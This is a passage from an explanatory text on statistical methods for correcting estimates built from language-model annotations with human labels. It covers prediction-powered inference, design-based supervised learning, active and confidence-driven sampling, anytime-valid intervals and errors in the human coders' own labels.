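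A model can make errors even if a random sample contains none. If it gets 1% of items wrong, 300 random checks will still find no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). A researcher who finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, when the checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of checks. For a rare category such as death threats, even an error rate of 1% can be too high.

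Rare categories also make sensitivity hard to measure, because only items that truly belong to the category count towards it. To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within five points, the researcher needs about 140 hostile comments. A random sample of 700 will contain that many if 20% of comments are hostile, but she would need about 14,000 if only 1% are. At that 1% rate, a random sample of 500 would typically contain five hostile comments. If the model caught four of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 28% to 99%. She can do better by having people check more of the items that the model flags, as long as she records the sampling probabilities.

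### Correcting an estimate

For a correction, the researcher doesn't have to measure the model's error precisely for its own sake. She only needs the corrected estimate to be precise enough. The variance of tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI) can be rearranged as

variance = Var(R) × [(1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / (n + N)]

The symbols are the same as in the earlier PPI formulas, with R for the reference label and ρ for its correlation with the model label. The squared correlation, ρ², is the share of the variation in the reference labels that the model's labels explain. The formula divides the explained variation by the total number of items, and the unexplained variation by only the number of items that people have labelled.

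If N is very large, the second term disappears. The variance of a human-only estimate is Var(R) / n, so n human labels combined with unlimited model labels are as precise as

effective sample size ≈ n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone. To halve the number of human labels, a researcher needs ρ² = 0.5, which is a correlation of about 0.71. To cut it to a tenth, she needs a correlation of about 0.95. At platform B's correlation of 0.73, 500 human labels are worth about 1,070 at most, compared with the 960 found earlier for 4,500 other comments.

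More model labels can't raise this ceiling. Chen and colleagues explain that, for scores, a curve relating the model's scores to the human ones may do better than a single weight. For yes-or-no labels, the researcher needs better information, such as labels from a better model or the model's probabilities.

The correlation can be low even when accuracy is high. For yes-or-no labels, the formulas that Chen and colleagues give for planning a study reduce to

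ρ² = p × (1 − p) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [q × (1 − q)]

where p is the true share and q is the share that the model flags. The next table shows how many human labels each one is worth, at most, when the researcher adds unlimited model labels.

| Sensitivity and specificity | 50% positive | 20% positive | 5% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
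| 0.90 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.07 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 17 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

A model that is 99% accurate could replace 96% of the human labels for a category that covers half the items, but only 50% for a category that covers 1% of them. For the rarer category, a model that is 90% accurate could replace almost none of the human labels.

The same variance formula shows how to divide a budget when the researcher can choose how many items the model labels. The cheapest way to reach a given precision is

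items labelled by the model / items labelled by people = √[ρ² / (1 − ρ²) × cost of a human label / cost of a model label]

In the study of liver patients' records described earlier, a model label cost about 1.2 cents and a person could process 20 notes an hour. If the person earns $60 an hour, a human label costs $3, which is 250 times as much. With platform B's correlation, the best ratio is about 17 model labels to each human label. A researcher who already has 100 model labels for each human label would therefore gain more by spending her next dollar on human labels.

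### Detecting a difference

Often the researcher wants to know whether two groups differ at all. The power of a study is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Older power formulas have no place for model labels, so Chen and colleagues derived new ones. For two groups of equal size and plentiful model labels, the formula is

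human labels per group = (2.80 / gap)² × [Var(R) × (1 − ρ²) in group A + Var(R) × (1 − ρ²) in group B]

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the usual 0.05 level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

Now suppose the platforms really do differ, with 20% of comments hostile on A and 25% on B. The model's error rates are the same as before.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile share | 20% | 25% |
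| Variance of reference labels | 0.160 | 0.188 |
| Squared correlation (ρ²) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Variance the model doesn't explain | 0.052 | 0.080 |

The unexplained variances add up to 0.133. The gap is 0.05, so the researcher needs (2.80 / 0.05)² × 0.133, or about 420 human labels per platform. Without the model, she would need about 1,090. If she has only 5,000 comments from each platform, the model's labels don't remove all the sampling error in the explained part, so she needs about 480.

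The size of the collection matters more when the gap is smaller. To detect a gap of 2.5 points, she would need about 1,630 human labels per platform with unlimited comments, but about 3,350 if she has only 5,000 comments. Even perfect labels would have to cover about 4,200 comments per platform to detect such a small gap, so with 5,000 she can tolerate little error in the labels. Chen and colleagues note that their formula can give a number larger than the collection. In that case, even labelling every comment by hand would not give the study the intended power.

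The calculation also depends on a guess about the model's accuracy. If the researcher collects 480 labels per platform and then finds that sensitivity and specificity are 0.80 on both, her power to detect the five-point gap is about 58% instead of 80%. She can reduce this risk by labelling a small pilot sample first, or by planning for a worse model than she expects. For regression coefficients, Chen and colleagues' method requires pilot data, because error rates alone don't show how closely the model's labels track the reference labels for a given coefficient.

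When people score two chatbots' answers to the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the people's scores and the differences in the model judge's scores, as in the machine-translation study described earlier. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation between the scores themselves, so a developer shouldn't use a judge's overall accuracy to plan a comparison.

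### What goes wrong in very small samples

These formulas assume that the researcher knows the best weight for the model's labels. When Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced tuning, they described the tuned estimator as "never worse than classical inference", which uses only human labels. This is true in large samples, but the noise from estimating the weight can exceed the gain in small ones, where researchers have the most use for the model because human labels are scarce.

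*No Free Lunch* works out the exact variance for small samples under cross-fitting, in which the researcher splits the human-labelled items in half, estimates the weight in each half and applies it to the other. The variance is the human-only variance, minus the gain from the model, plus a loss from error in estimating the weight and a small term for the dependence between the halves. The loss shrinks quickly as the sample grows. For normally distributed data and unlimited model labels, the formula gives the following results at platform B's correlation of 0.73.

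| Human labels | Effective sample size if the best weight is known | Effective sample size with an estimated weight | Lowest correlation at which the model helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 | 31 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 107 | 94 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 214 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 1,070 | 1,055 | 0.06 |

With splitting, the lowest useful correlation is 1 / √(n/2 − 2), a little higher than the 1 / √(n − 2) without it. With 20 labels, the researcher loses more than half the gain she expected. With 100 or more, the loss hardly matters unless the model is very poor.

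Real data can require more labels than the formula suggests. In one of the paper's tests, predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. By the formula, predictions this good should help with as few as 8 labels, but with cross-fitting they began to help at about 20.

Without the split, the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than the human-only one, even when the estimate is less accurate. In the AlphaFold test, 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time. With so few labels, a narrower interval therefore does not prove that the model has helped.

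### Does correction beat human labels alone?

Several teams have tested corrections on datasets in which every item had a human label. They hid most of the labels and checked how well each method recovered the result from the full set of labels, but their findings on how many labels are needed seem to conflict.

| Study | Items with human labels | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues | 125 to 2,500 | Correction better up to 500, about equal at 1,250 | Distance from the target |
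| Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues | 200, 1,000 and 5,000 | Correction better on average | Distance from the target |
| *Beyond Hard Labels* | 100 to 450 | Design-based supervised learning (DSL) better in all nine comparisons | Distance from the target |
| Baumann and colleagues | 25 to 1,000 | Human labels alone best on average at 1,000 | Whether the verdict on significance was right |

In their simulation with congressional bills, Ludwig and colleagues also revealed the human labels for some of the 5,000 bills in each sample and used them to correct the coefficient. When the topic was the outcome and there were 250 human labels, the corrected coefficient had a smaller average squared error in every combination than the one estimated from the human labels alone. When the topic was the explanatory variable, its error was smaller in many combinations but not all.

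The correction removed the bias at every sample size, but the confidence intervals were somewhat too narrow in the smallest samples. Median coverage was about 90% with 125 labels, 93% with 250, 94% with 500 and 95% with 1,250. With 125 labels, the interval would therefore miss the target value about twice as often as it should.

For GPT-4o, the uncorrected intervals had a median coverage of 92%, slightly better than the 89% for corrected intervals with 125 labels. But the uncorrected ones were much less dependable. Their coverage was 63% or lower in the worst 5% of combinations, compared with 85% or lower for the corrected ones.

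The advantage over human labels alone had disappeared by 1,250 labels, probably because Ludwig and colleagues' correction gives the model's labels full weight. The same happens on platform B, where basic PPI and the human-only estimate both have a standard error of 1.13 points if people label 1,250 of the 5,000 comments. With 250 human labels, the standard error is 2.06 points for basic PPI and 2.53 for the human-only estimate.

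The results in *Beyond Hard Labels* also show that the weight given to the model's labels matters. When each model gave a single category per text, the PPI-style correction at full weight had a larger error than human labels alone in at least seven of the nine comparisons. DSL, which uses the human labels to estimate how much weight to give the model's labels, had a smaller error in all nine.

But DSL's gains were modest, even with models from 2026. Judging by the reported errors, its single-category version was as accurate as the human-only method would be with 15% to 48% more labels. In the protest data with GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, DSL with 450 human labels matched the human-only method with about 670. Part of this gain may not come from the language model, because DSL also used facts such as the year and region to predict the labels, which the human-only method did not do.

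In the benchmark by Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues, PPI and DSL did better on average than expert labels alone, even with 1,000 or 5,000 expert labels. Corrections are therefore unlikely to stop helping once a study has 1,000 human labels.

### Why human labels alone did best in one test

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies on their collection of social science tasks. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of the hypotheses that should have shown no difference gave a false finding. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised the rate to between 30% and 38%. DSL reduced false findings substantially. Confidence-driven inference, which chooses the texts for people to check and then corrects the estimate, brought the rate down to the intended 5%.

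The corrected methods missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, the human-only method had an overall risk of about 20%, the lowest on average of all the remedies. It also missed the fewest real differences at any given rate of false findings. Baumann and colleagues recommend collecting more human labels before trying more sophisticated uses of the model, though they found that model labels can still reduce the risk when a researcher has very few human labels.

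The conflict with the other studies comes partly from what Baumann and colleagues measured. A method that never reported a difference would score 50% on their overall risk measure, so a valid but cautious method can score worse than an invalid one that reports differences freely. The comparison with the uncorrected mixture is also misleading, because that mixture missed fewer real differences partly by reporting too many differences overall.

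The reference verdicts also came from all the human labels in a dataset, up to about 10,000. Suppose a difference is three standard errors from zero with 10,000 labels. With a random 1,000 of them, it will typically be about one standard error from zero and will reach significance only 16% of the time. A correction that makes those 1,000 labels as informative as 1,900 raises this to 26%. Both methods would usually fail to match the reference verdict, even if their estimates and intervals were sound.

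This doesn't explain why human labels alone did better than the corrections, since a more precise estimate should miss fewer differences. Three features of the test probably contributed:

- Some collections were small. Baumann and colleagues included a task if people had labelled no more than 70% of its texts. At 1,000 labels, at least seven of the remaining tasks had fewer than 2,500 texts. With platform B's correlation, adding model labels makes 1,000 human labels worth about 1,900 in a collection of 10,000, but only 1,250 in a collection of 1,600.
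- Many of the models were weak, and some tasks had F1 scores of only about 0.2. Choosing the best model for each task with the human labels lowered the risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.
- The corrections themselves can be unstable, as DSL was on the misinformation dataset in the benchmark by Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues.

The test doesn't show how much each of these mattered. It is good evidence that a correction can fail to beat human labels in practice, especially with a weak model or a small collection, but poor evidence that model labels are useless to someone with 1,000 human labels, a strong model and a million texts.

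### When does correction beat doing nothing?

*Bias Correction Requires 600–1000 Ground Truth Samples*, an online note, claims that corrections need 600 to 1,000 human labels to be worthwhile, but it doesn't name the study behind its figures. According to the note, correcting with 200 to 400 labels can produce more error than leaving the estimates uncorrected. This doesn't show whether using human labels alone is better.

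The claim is plausible for some studies, because a correction removes bias but adds variance. If the collection is large, the correction lowers the total error once the number of human labels exceeds about

Var(R) × (1 − ρ²) / bias²

For a model with the same correlation as on platform B, the break-even point depends heavily on the size of the bias.

| Bias of the uncorrected share | Human labels needed to break even |
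|---|---|
| 6 points | 21 |
| 2 points | 190 |
| 1 point | 750 |
| 0.5 points | 3,000 |

Corrections would therefore start to help at 600 to 1,000 human labels in a study whose uncorrected estimates were off by about one point, but with very few labels in a study with platform B's bias. No single threshold can be right for both, and measuring platform B's bias to within one point would itself take about 3,700 human labels.

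Coverage matters as well as total error. In the note, correction raised coverage from about 77% to about 95%, while standard errors became 4 to 10 times as large. An increase of that size is normal when a few human labels are used to correct a large collection. With 50,000 comments from platform B, 500 of them labelled by people, the uncorrected share has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points but is six points too high, while the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

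## Which items should people check?

The corrections work only if every item has a known, non-zero chance of reaching a human coder. These chances can differ between items, and varying them can reduce the number of human labels a researcher needs. But sending coders only the doubtful items biases the correction. Suppose each of platform B's 5,000 labels comes with a confidence score from the model.

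| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| False positives | 240 | 160 |
| Misses | 60 | 40 |
| Error rate | 30% | 5% |
| Average correction | −18 points | −3 points |

If people check only 500 low-confidence comments, the average correction is −18 points. Applying it to all the comments lowers the estimate from 26% to 8%, when the true share is 20%. Applying it only to the low-confidence fifth gives 22.4%, which is still too high because nobody has looked for the 200 errors among the high-confidence comments.

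Now suppose she draws 300 of the low-confidence comments at random and 200 of the others, so the sampling probabilities are 0.30 and 0.05. A typical sample has 54 more false positives than misses in the first group and 6 more in the second. The plain average correction is −60 / 500, or −12 points, which is wrong too. Inverse probability weighting divides each error by its comment's chance of selection:

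(−54 / 0.30 − 6 / 0.05) / 5,000 = −300 / 5,000 = −6 points

The estimate is then 20%. The corrected labels in design-based supervised learning use the same weights.

A computer draws the comments, and the researcher saves each one's probability of being drawn next to its label. Coders must not swap a drawn comment for an easier one. If the researcher makes two independent draws, a comment's chance of being drawn is one minus the chance that it is in neither. For example, if she randomly draws 2% of all comments and then 20% of the flagged ones, a flagged comment's chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.80, or 21.6%.

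### How many from each group?

Drawing a set number of items from each of several groups is called stratified sampling. The most precise estimate comes from a rule that survey statisticians call Neyman allocation:

checks in a group ∝ items in the group × standard deviation of the reference label within it

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the reference label is once the researcher knows the model label. On platform B, 69% of flagged comments are hostile, so the standard deviation is 0.46. Only 2.7% of unflagged comments are hostile, which gives 0.16. Multiplying each standard deviation by the size of its group, 1,300 flagged and 3,700 unflagged comments, gives about 600 for both, so she should split her 500 checks evenly. This lowers her standard error from 1.29 points with random checks to 1.15, and she would need about 650 random checks to get the same standard error.

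When the model's sensitivity equals its specificity, it is best to split the checks evenly between items the model put in the category and items it left out. This helps most with rare categories. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and people check random items, each human label is worth at most 2.8 human labels used without the model when the category covers half the items, but only 1.07 when it covers 1%. With an even split, it is worth up to 2.8 in both cases.

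For very rare categories, though, the confidence interval becomes unreliable. Suppose 1% of 100,000 comments are hostile, and 100 of the 89,200 comments the model doesn't flag are hostile. If coders check 250 unflagged comments at random, there is about a three-in-four chance that they will find no hostile ones. The usual formula then treats the unflagged group as free of misses, although 250 clean checks can only rule out a hostile share above about 1.2%. If the coders find one hostile comment, it stands for 357 comments and raises the estimated hostile share of all comments by 0.36 percentage points.

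### Active statistical inference

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gives each item its own probability of being checked by a person. A model first labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. The researcher scales these scores so that they add up to the number of human labels she can afford, then mixes them with a uniform probability. Each item is selected independently, so the number of human labels varies slightly around the budget. The researcher then weights the errors as above. If all the probabilities are equal, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI).

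In a sequential version, the researcher goes through the items one at a time and can retrain the model as labels come in. This is valid as long as the probability of choosing each item for human labelling depends only on what she knew before seeing its human label. In one experiment, Zrnic and Candès needed over 80% fewer human labels than the human-only method for the same precision.

The variance of an estimated average shows what can go wrong:

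variance = [Var(Y) + average of (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)] / number of items

Here Y is the reference label, f is the prediction and π is the sampling probability. A wrong yes-or-no label adds 9 to the sum used to compute that average if π is 0.1, but 999 if π is 0.001, so a very small π is dangerous wherever the model might be wrong. The best π is proportional to the typical size of the error, which for yes-or-no labels is the square root of the error rate.

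The next table applies this to platform B with 500 checks. The last column compares the part of the variance that depends on π with its value under random checking. In the last two rows, the model's confidence is 70% for the first group, which is the correct figure, and 99% for the second, which is too high because only 95% of those labels are right.

| How the researcher sets π | Low-confidence checks | High-confidence checks | Variance from checking |
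|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all comments | 100 | 400 | 1.00 |
| Proportional to the square root of the error rate | 190 | 310 | 0.81 |
| Proportional to the error rate | 300 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Proportional to one minus stated confidence | 441 | 59 | 3.06 |
| Halfway between the fourth row and equal | 271 | 229 | 0.91 |

Slight overconfidence triples the variance, because each of the few checks in the high-confidence group represents 68 comments. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is much less precise than one from random checks. Mixing in a uniform probability removes most of the increase in variance, and Zrnic and Candès use a half-and-half mix as their default in the sequential version. For yes-or-no labels, their usual uncertainty score is proportional to the model's estimated error rate. Choosing checks by that score gains nothing here, even if the estimated error rates are correct,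 as the third row shows.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use an initial batch of human labels to estimate where the model makes errors. They then choose the mix of uniform and uncertainty-based checking that gives the lowest variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. They tested this on GPT-4o's labels for political bias, politeness and misinformation. Checking items with probability proportional to one minus the model's stated confidence often gave wide confidence intervals. The robust method was essentially never worse than uniform checking, though its performance depends on how large a mistake the researcher allows for.

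The best items to check also depend on the question. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, consider the odds ratio for an enlarged heart between patients aged 40 or over and younger ones. By their formula, an X-ray's probability should be proportional to

typical error / [group's share of patients × rate in the group × (1 − rate in the group)]

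Suppose younger patients make up 20% of the X-rays and 5% of them have the condition, compared with 15% of older patients. If the typical error is the same in both groups, a younger patient's X-ray should be about 11 times as likely to be checked. OPAL learns a smooth curve that turns uncertainty scores into probabilities of being checked, for the chosen target. On a large public set of chest X-rays, it made the human labels worth nearly three times their number. A researcher can reuse these labels for a later question because she knows the probabilities, but the labels may be less informative for that question.

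### Confidence-driven inference

Confidence-driven inference, which kept false findings at the intended 5% in the tests by Baumann and colleagues, adapts active inference to language models. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, describe these steps:

1. The language model labels every text.
2. In a second prompt, it gives the probability that its answer is right.
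3. People label a first batch of texts. The researcher uses them to train a small model that predicts the squared labelling error from the stated confidence.
4. She sets each remaining text's probability in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error. For a regression coefficient, she also multiplies by how strongly the text affects that coefficient.
5. She retrains the small model after every 50 to 100 human labels.
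6. She calculates the estimate with inverse probability weights, and with a tuned weight λ on the model's labels, as in PPI++.

The third step is an important safeguard, because it replaces the language model's stated confidence with an error rate learned from human labels.

The tests covered five quantities, using GPT-4o and 500 human labels. The texts were 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles. The intervals were meant to have 90% coverage, and the gains are increases in effective sample size compared with using human labels alone.

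| Target quantity | Uncorrected coverage | Confidence-driven coverage | Gain, random checks | Gain, confidence-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 52% | 95% | −17% | 30% |
| Effect of words like "we" on politeness | 69% | 94% | −8% | 319% |
| Odds ratio linking words like "proven" to concern about warming | 0% | 96% | 14% | 103% |
| Share of articles leaning left | 2% | 97% | 21% | 30% |
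| Share of articles leaning right | 90% | 91% | 61% | 64% |

GPT-4o agreed with people most closely on the headlines, but its uncorrected odds ratio for the headlines was in the wrong direction, and the intervals never contained the target.

The last two columns overstate the benefit of choosing texts carefully. The confidence-driven version also tuned the weight given to the model's labels, while the random-check version gave them full weight, so part of each difference comes from the tuning. Tuning probably can't explain the 319% gain, though, since GPT-4o's politeness labels agreed only moderately with people's. Much of that gain probably came from checking the texts that most affect the coefficient.

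Gligorić and colleagues also tested uninformative confidence scores by adding random noise to GPT-4o's scores for the headlines until the scores barely separated right labels from wrong ones. Gains were smaller throughout this test, but the noise reduced the gain only from 43% to 41%, and coverage stayed at 94%. When confidence doesn't predict errors, the small model in the third step should learn to predict roughly the same error for every text, which makes the checks nearly random. The small drop suggests that most of the gain in this test came from tuning λ.

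Tuning λ ensures that, for a given set of probabilities, the model's labels don't make the estimate worse, but it can't make up for badly chosen probabilities. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that poor probabilities could make the estimate less accurate than one based on human labels alone.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

A researcher who pays for labels one at a time will want to stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. But an ordinary 95% interval has 95% coverage only if she chose the sample size without looking at the results. Suppose 5% of comments are hostile and she first calculates an interval after 50 random checks. There is an 8% chance that none of the 50 is hostile, in which case the usual formula gives an interval of zero width at 0% and she stops with a wrong answer. More generally, the estimated width varies by chance, and she is more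 likely to stop when it is too small.

Stopping at the first significant result causes a similar problem. If there is no real difference and a researcher tests for one ten times, at equal intervals as the data come in, at least one test will be significant in about 19% of studies.

An anytime-valid interval covers the target at every point in the study with 95% probability, so she can look after every label and stop whenever she likes. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a candidate value, such as a hostile share of 26%. After each comment, the gambler's money is multiplied by

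1 + β × (corrected label − candidate value)

where β is the size and direction of the bet, fixed before the label arrives. If the candidate is right, the bracket averages zero and the gambler has no advantage. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If the true share is 20%, a gambler who bets on low labels will tend to get richer. The interval contains every candidate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

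The bets must be small enough that one comment can't push the gambler's money below zero. Very small sampling probabilities produce extreme corrected labels, so these methods set a minimum probability.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such intervals with active checking in a method called AAELI. As labels arrive, AAELI estimates how uncertain the human label is for each kind of item and sets the probability of checking an item in proportion to that uncertainty. It also learns how best to combine the outputs of several model judges.

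One test of AAELI used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the same answer as people did, which was about 62% of the time. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, supplied the additional judgments. To get an interval 10 percentage points wide, AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average. The best competing method, an anytime-valid version of the robust sampling method by Li and colleagues, needed about 1,100. At the same width, AAELI needed 483 labels instead of 566 for the political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 for misinformation in headlines.

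Being free to stop labelling at any time means collecting more labels or accepting wider intervals. By the usual formula, a researcher who fixes the sample size in advance needs only about 360 randomly chosen human labels, and no model, to get an interval 10 points wide around 62%. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, AAELI's anytime-valid intervals averaged 5.4 points wide after 10,000 items, compared with 3.4 for its ordinary intervals. Anytime-valid intervals suit a team that monitors a continuous stream of answers, but most researchers studying a fixed collection can choose the sample size beforehand.

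The same simulation compared ways of choosing items while keeping the rest of AAELI unchanged. At a width of 6 points, the learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels than random checks and nearly matched the best possible rule. Checking the items on which the judges were most uncertain did about as well as random checks, and checking those on which they disagreed did much worse. In the simulated data, human answers were close to a coin toss for a fifth of the items, and these items were hard to identify from the judges' scores. The set-up therefore favours a method that learns from human labels. The results still show that disagreement between models can be a poor guide to where human labels are most useful.

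### When the human labels are not a random sample

Often the only human labels available were collected for another purpose. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, tested whether PPI can correct for an unrepresentative sample of people. They had GPT-4o answer three foreign-policy survey experiments in the role of each human respondent. They then drew human samples that over-represented groups such as conservatives, men or highly educated people, and used GPT-4o's answers to adjust the estimated treatment effect.

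Across 120,000 draws, the adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction 53.9% of the time but reduced the error 40.7% of the time, because it sometimes overshot. For every experiment and sample size, the average error was higher with the adjustment than with the unadjusted human sample. With a quarter of the respondents, for example, the typical error was 0.091 with PPI and 0.075 without it.

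This is only indirect evidence about labelled texts, since GPT-4o predicted people's answers instead of classifying what they wrote. GPT-4o was also a weak predictor. In balanced samples the best weight for its answers was about 0.12, but the test with skewed samples used a weight of 1. Zhu and colleagues add that the treatment effects may have differed little between groups, which would leave little bias to correct. Still, the test shows that using PPI doesn't make a skewed sample representative.

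How much a researcher can learn from a convenience sample depends on why those items were labelled. The bias is easiest to correct when selection depended only on something she knows about every item. Suppose the 1,000 low-confidence comments from the first example are the ones about politics, and an earlier project labelled 400 of them and 100 of the 4,000 others. The average correction is −18 points for the political comments and −3 for the others. Averaging over all 500 labelled comments gives a correction of −15 points and a hostile share of 11%. If she instead weights the two groups by their size in the collection, the correction is 0.2 × (−18) + 0.8 × (−3), or −6 points, and the estimate is 20%. This assumes that, within each topic, the labelled comments are like the unlabelled ones. If coders had skipped the ambiguous comments, weighting by topic would not fix the resulting bias.

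If selection depended on the true category, as in the earlier sample of 250 hostile and 250 civil comments, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, provided the model's error rates are the same in the rest of the collection. If some items had no chance of selection, weighting cannot be used to estimate the model's errors on them. For example, if a tenth of the comments could not have been selected, anywhere from 0% to 100% of that tenth could be hostile, so the hostile share of the whole collection is uncertain by ten percentage points even before sampling error. The researcher can report that range or limit her conclusion to the comments that coders could have checked.

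Checking a small random sample is usually better. With platform B's error rates, people who check 100 randomly chosen comments can estimate the model's average error with a standard error of about 3 points. That would usually be enough to show that a correction of −15 points is wrong, and the 100 labels also give a valid estimate of their own.

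## What if the human labels are wrong too?

Every correction based on human labels moves the estimate towards what the coders would have found if they had labelled everything. The examples so far have treated the coders' labels as reference labels. Suppose the coders on platform B don't know its slang and mistake 5% of the civil comments for hostile ones. If they read all 5,000 comments, they would call 1,200 (24%) hostile, while careful readers who know the slang would find 20%.

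Prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning (DSL) would both bring the researcher's estimate to about 24%. More human labels would only narrow the confidence interval around that figure.

### Slips, shared bias and disagreement

Some wrong labels are slips, as when a tired coder clicks the wrong button. Random slips inflate the share of a rare category, because more comments can be wrongly added to it than wrongly removed. If each coder mislabels a random 5% of comments on platform B, the measured hostile share is 23% instead of 20%. If three coders label each comment independently and the majority decides, only 0.7% of labels are wrong and the measured share falls to 20.4%.

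A majority vote doesn't help when coders share a bias, as with the slang. Biases can also develop during the work. Beck found that annotators became slightly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more of the task. If coders finished platform A before starting on B, this drift would make B look more civil than it is, so the researcher should shuffle the comments from the two platforms together.

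Coders may also disagree about what the category means. For example, when two friends trade insults as a joke, one coder may call this hostile while another doesn't. If the codebook doesn't cover joking, neither has made a mistake. Hiring more coders would give a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view, but it wouldn't show which view is right.

### When the model is closer to the truth than the coders

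Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025), in *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance*, first treated human labels as the standard. They collected human labels for more than 10,000 video ads and related the ads' features to quality ratings from a consumer panel. When they used labels from off-the-shelf models instead, some estimated effects were significant in the opposite direction. They then trained a model on the human labels, and on many features it agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. *Are AI Models Smart Enough Yet to Measure Ad Performance?* (2026), an SMU news article, reports that the trained model also outperformed individual coders on ads that at least three people had coded.

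If a model is less noisy than a single coder, that coder's labels are a poor standard for correcting it. The team revised the paper to focus on this problem and renamed it *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*. The revised version uses 10,489 television ads with 14,164 human annotations, about 1.35 per ad, so most ads had only one coder.

Suppose coders score how much of a story each ad tells, and each extra point truly raises the ad's quality rating by 1. Random errors in the scores shrink the estimated effect from 1 to the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between ads. Sampling noise in the monthly index of economic uncertainty had the same effect.

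In the next table, the true scores and a coder's errors each have a variance of 4, and the model's errors have a variance of 1.

| Scores used in the regression | Reliability | Estimated effect (true effect: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One coder | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of four coders | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model, uncorrected | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model, corrected with one coder's scores | – | 0.5 |

The correction makes the estimate worse, and more labels of the same kind don't help. On the real ads, the uncorrected estimates were sometimes closer to a proxy for the true effect than the human estimates were, mainly on features where coders disagreed most. But nobody observed the true effects, and the proxy is an estimate adjusted for reliability, so it depends on assumptions about the errors. Random errors in the human labels shrink a coefficient without changing its sign, so they can't explain the reversed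 effects in the first version of the paper.

A researcher can't identify such cases from the usual accuracy figures, because agreement between a model and a coder is low whichever of them is noisy. The paper's diagnostic therefore treats both sets of labels as noisy measurements. With a second coder, a researcher can estimate the model's reliability. In the example, the two coders' scores correlate at 0.5, and the model's scores correlate at 0.63 with each coder's. If all the errors are independent, the model's reliability is 0.63² / 0.5, or about 0.8. But if the model and both coders mistake fast editing for a story, the calculation counts their shared mistake as reliability.

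The paper also proposes an instrumental-variable estimator, which uses a second coder's scores to remove the noise in the first coder's. In its simplest form,

effect = covariance of second coder's score and outcome / covariance of the two coders' scores

Both covariances are 4 in the example, so the estimate is 1, the true effect. This requires two coders to score ads whose outcomes are known, and it makes two assumptions:

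- The coders' errors are unrelated to each other. If the errors had a covariance of 2, the estimate would be 4/6, or 0.67. Coders who discuss hard cases may agree more while breaking this assumption.
- The second coder's errors are unrelated to the outcome. If she gives higher story scores to ads she enjoys, and consumers enjoy the same ads, the estimate will be too high.

A second model is a doubtful substitute for the second human coder because models share much of their training text, as Ludwig and colleagues also warn.

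Unreliable coders also increase the amount of human labelling the estimator needs. If the outcome is noisy, the researcher needs about 1 / reliability times as many ads as she would with perfect scores, and two people have to score each one. At a reliability of 0.5, for example, she needs about twice as many ads.

For yes-or-no labels, the simple formula overshoots. Suppose half the ads tell a story, the true effect is 10, and each coder has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. One coder's labels give an estimate of 8, and the formula gives 12.5. This happens because the errors depend on the truth. A wrong label is always too low when the ad tells a story and too high when it doesn't. Latent-class models are designed for this kind of label, and *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* also works from several imperfect labels.

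### Adding a few expert rulings

In many projects, two coders read a sample and an expert rules on some of the items. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, use these rulings to correct the coders, then use the corrected coders to correct the model. This takes two formulas:

improved coder label = h + (E / φ) × (A − h)

corrected label = g + (R / π) × (improved coder label − g)

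A is the expert's ruling, E is 1 if the expert ruled on the item and 0 if not, and φ is the known probability that the expert rules on an item the coders have read. h is a prediction of the ruling from the coders' labels, the model's label and other known facts. The second formula is ordinary DSL with the improved coder label in place of the reference label.

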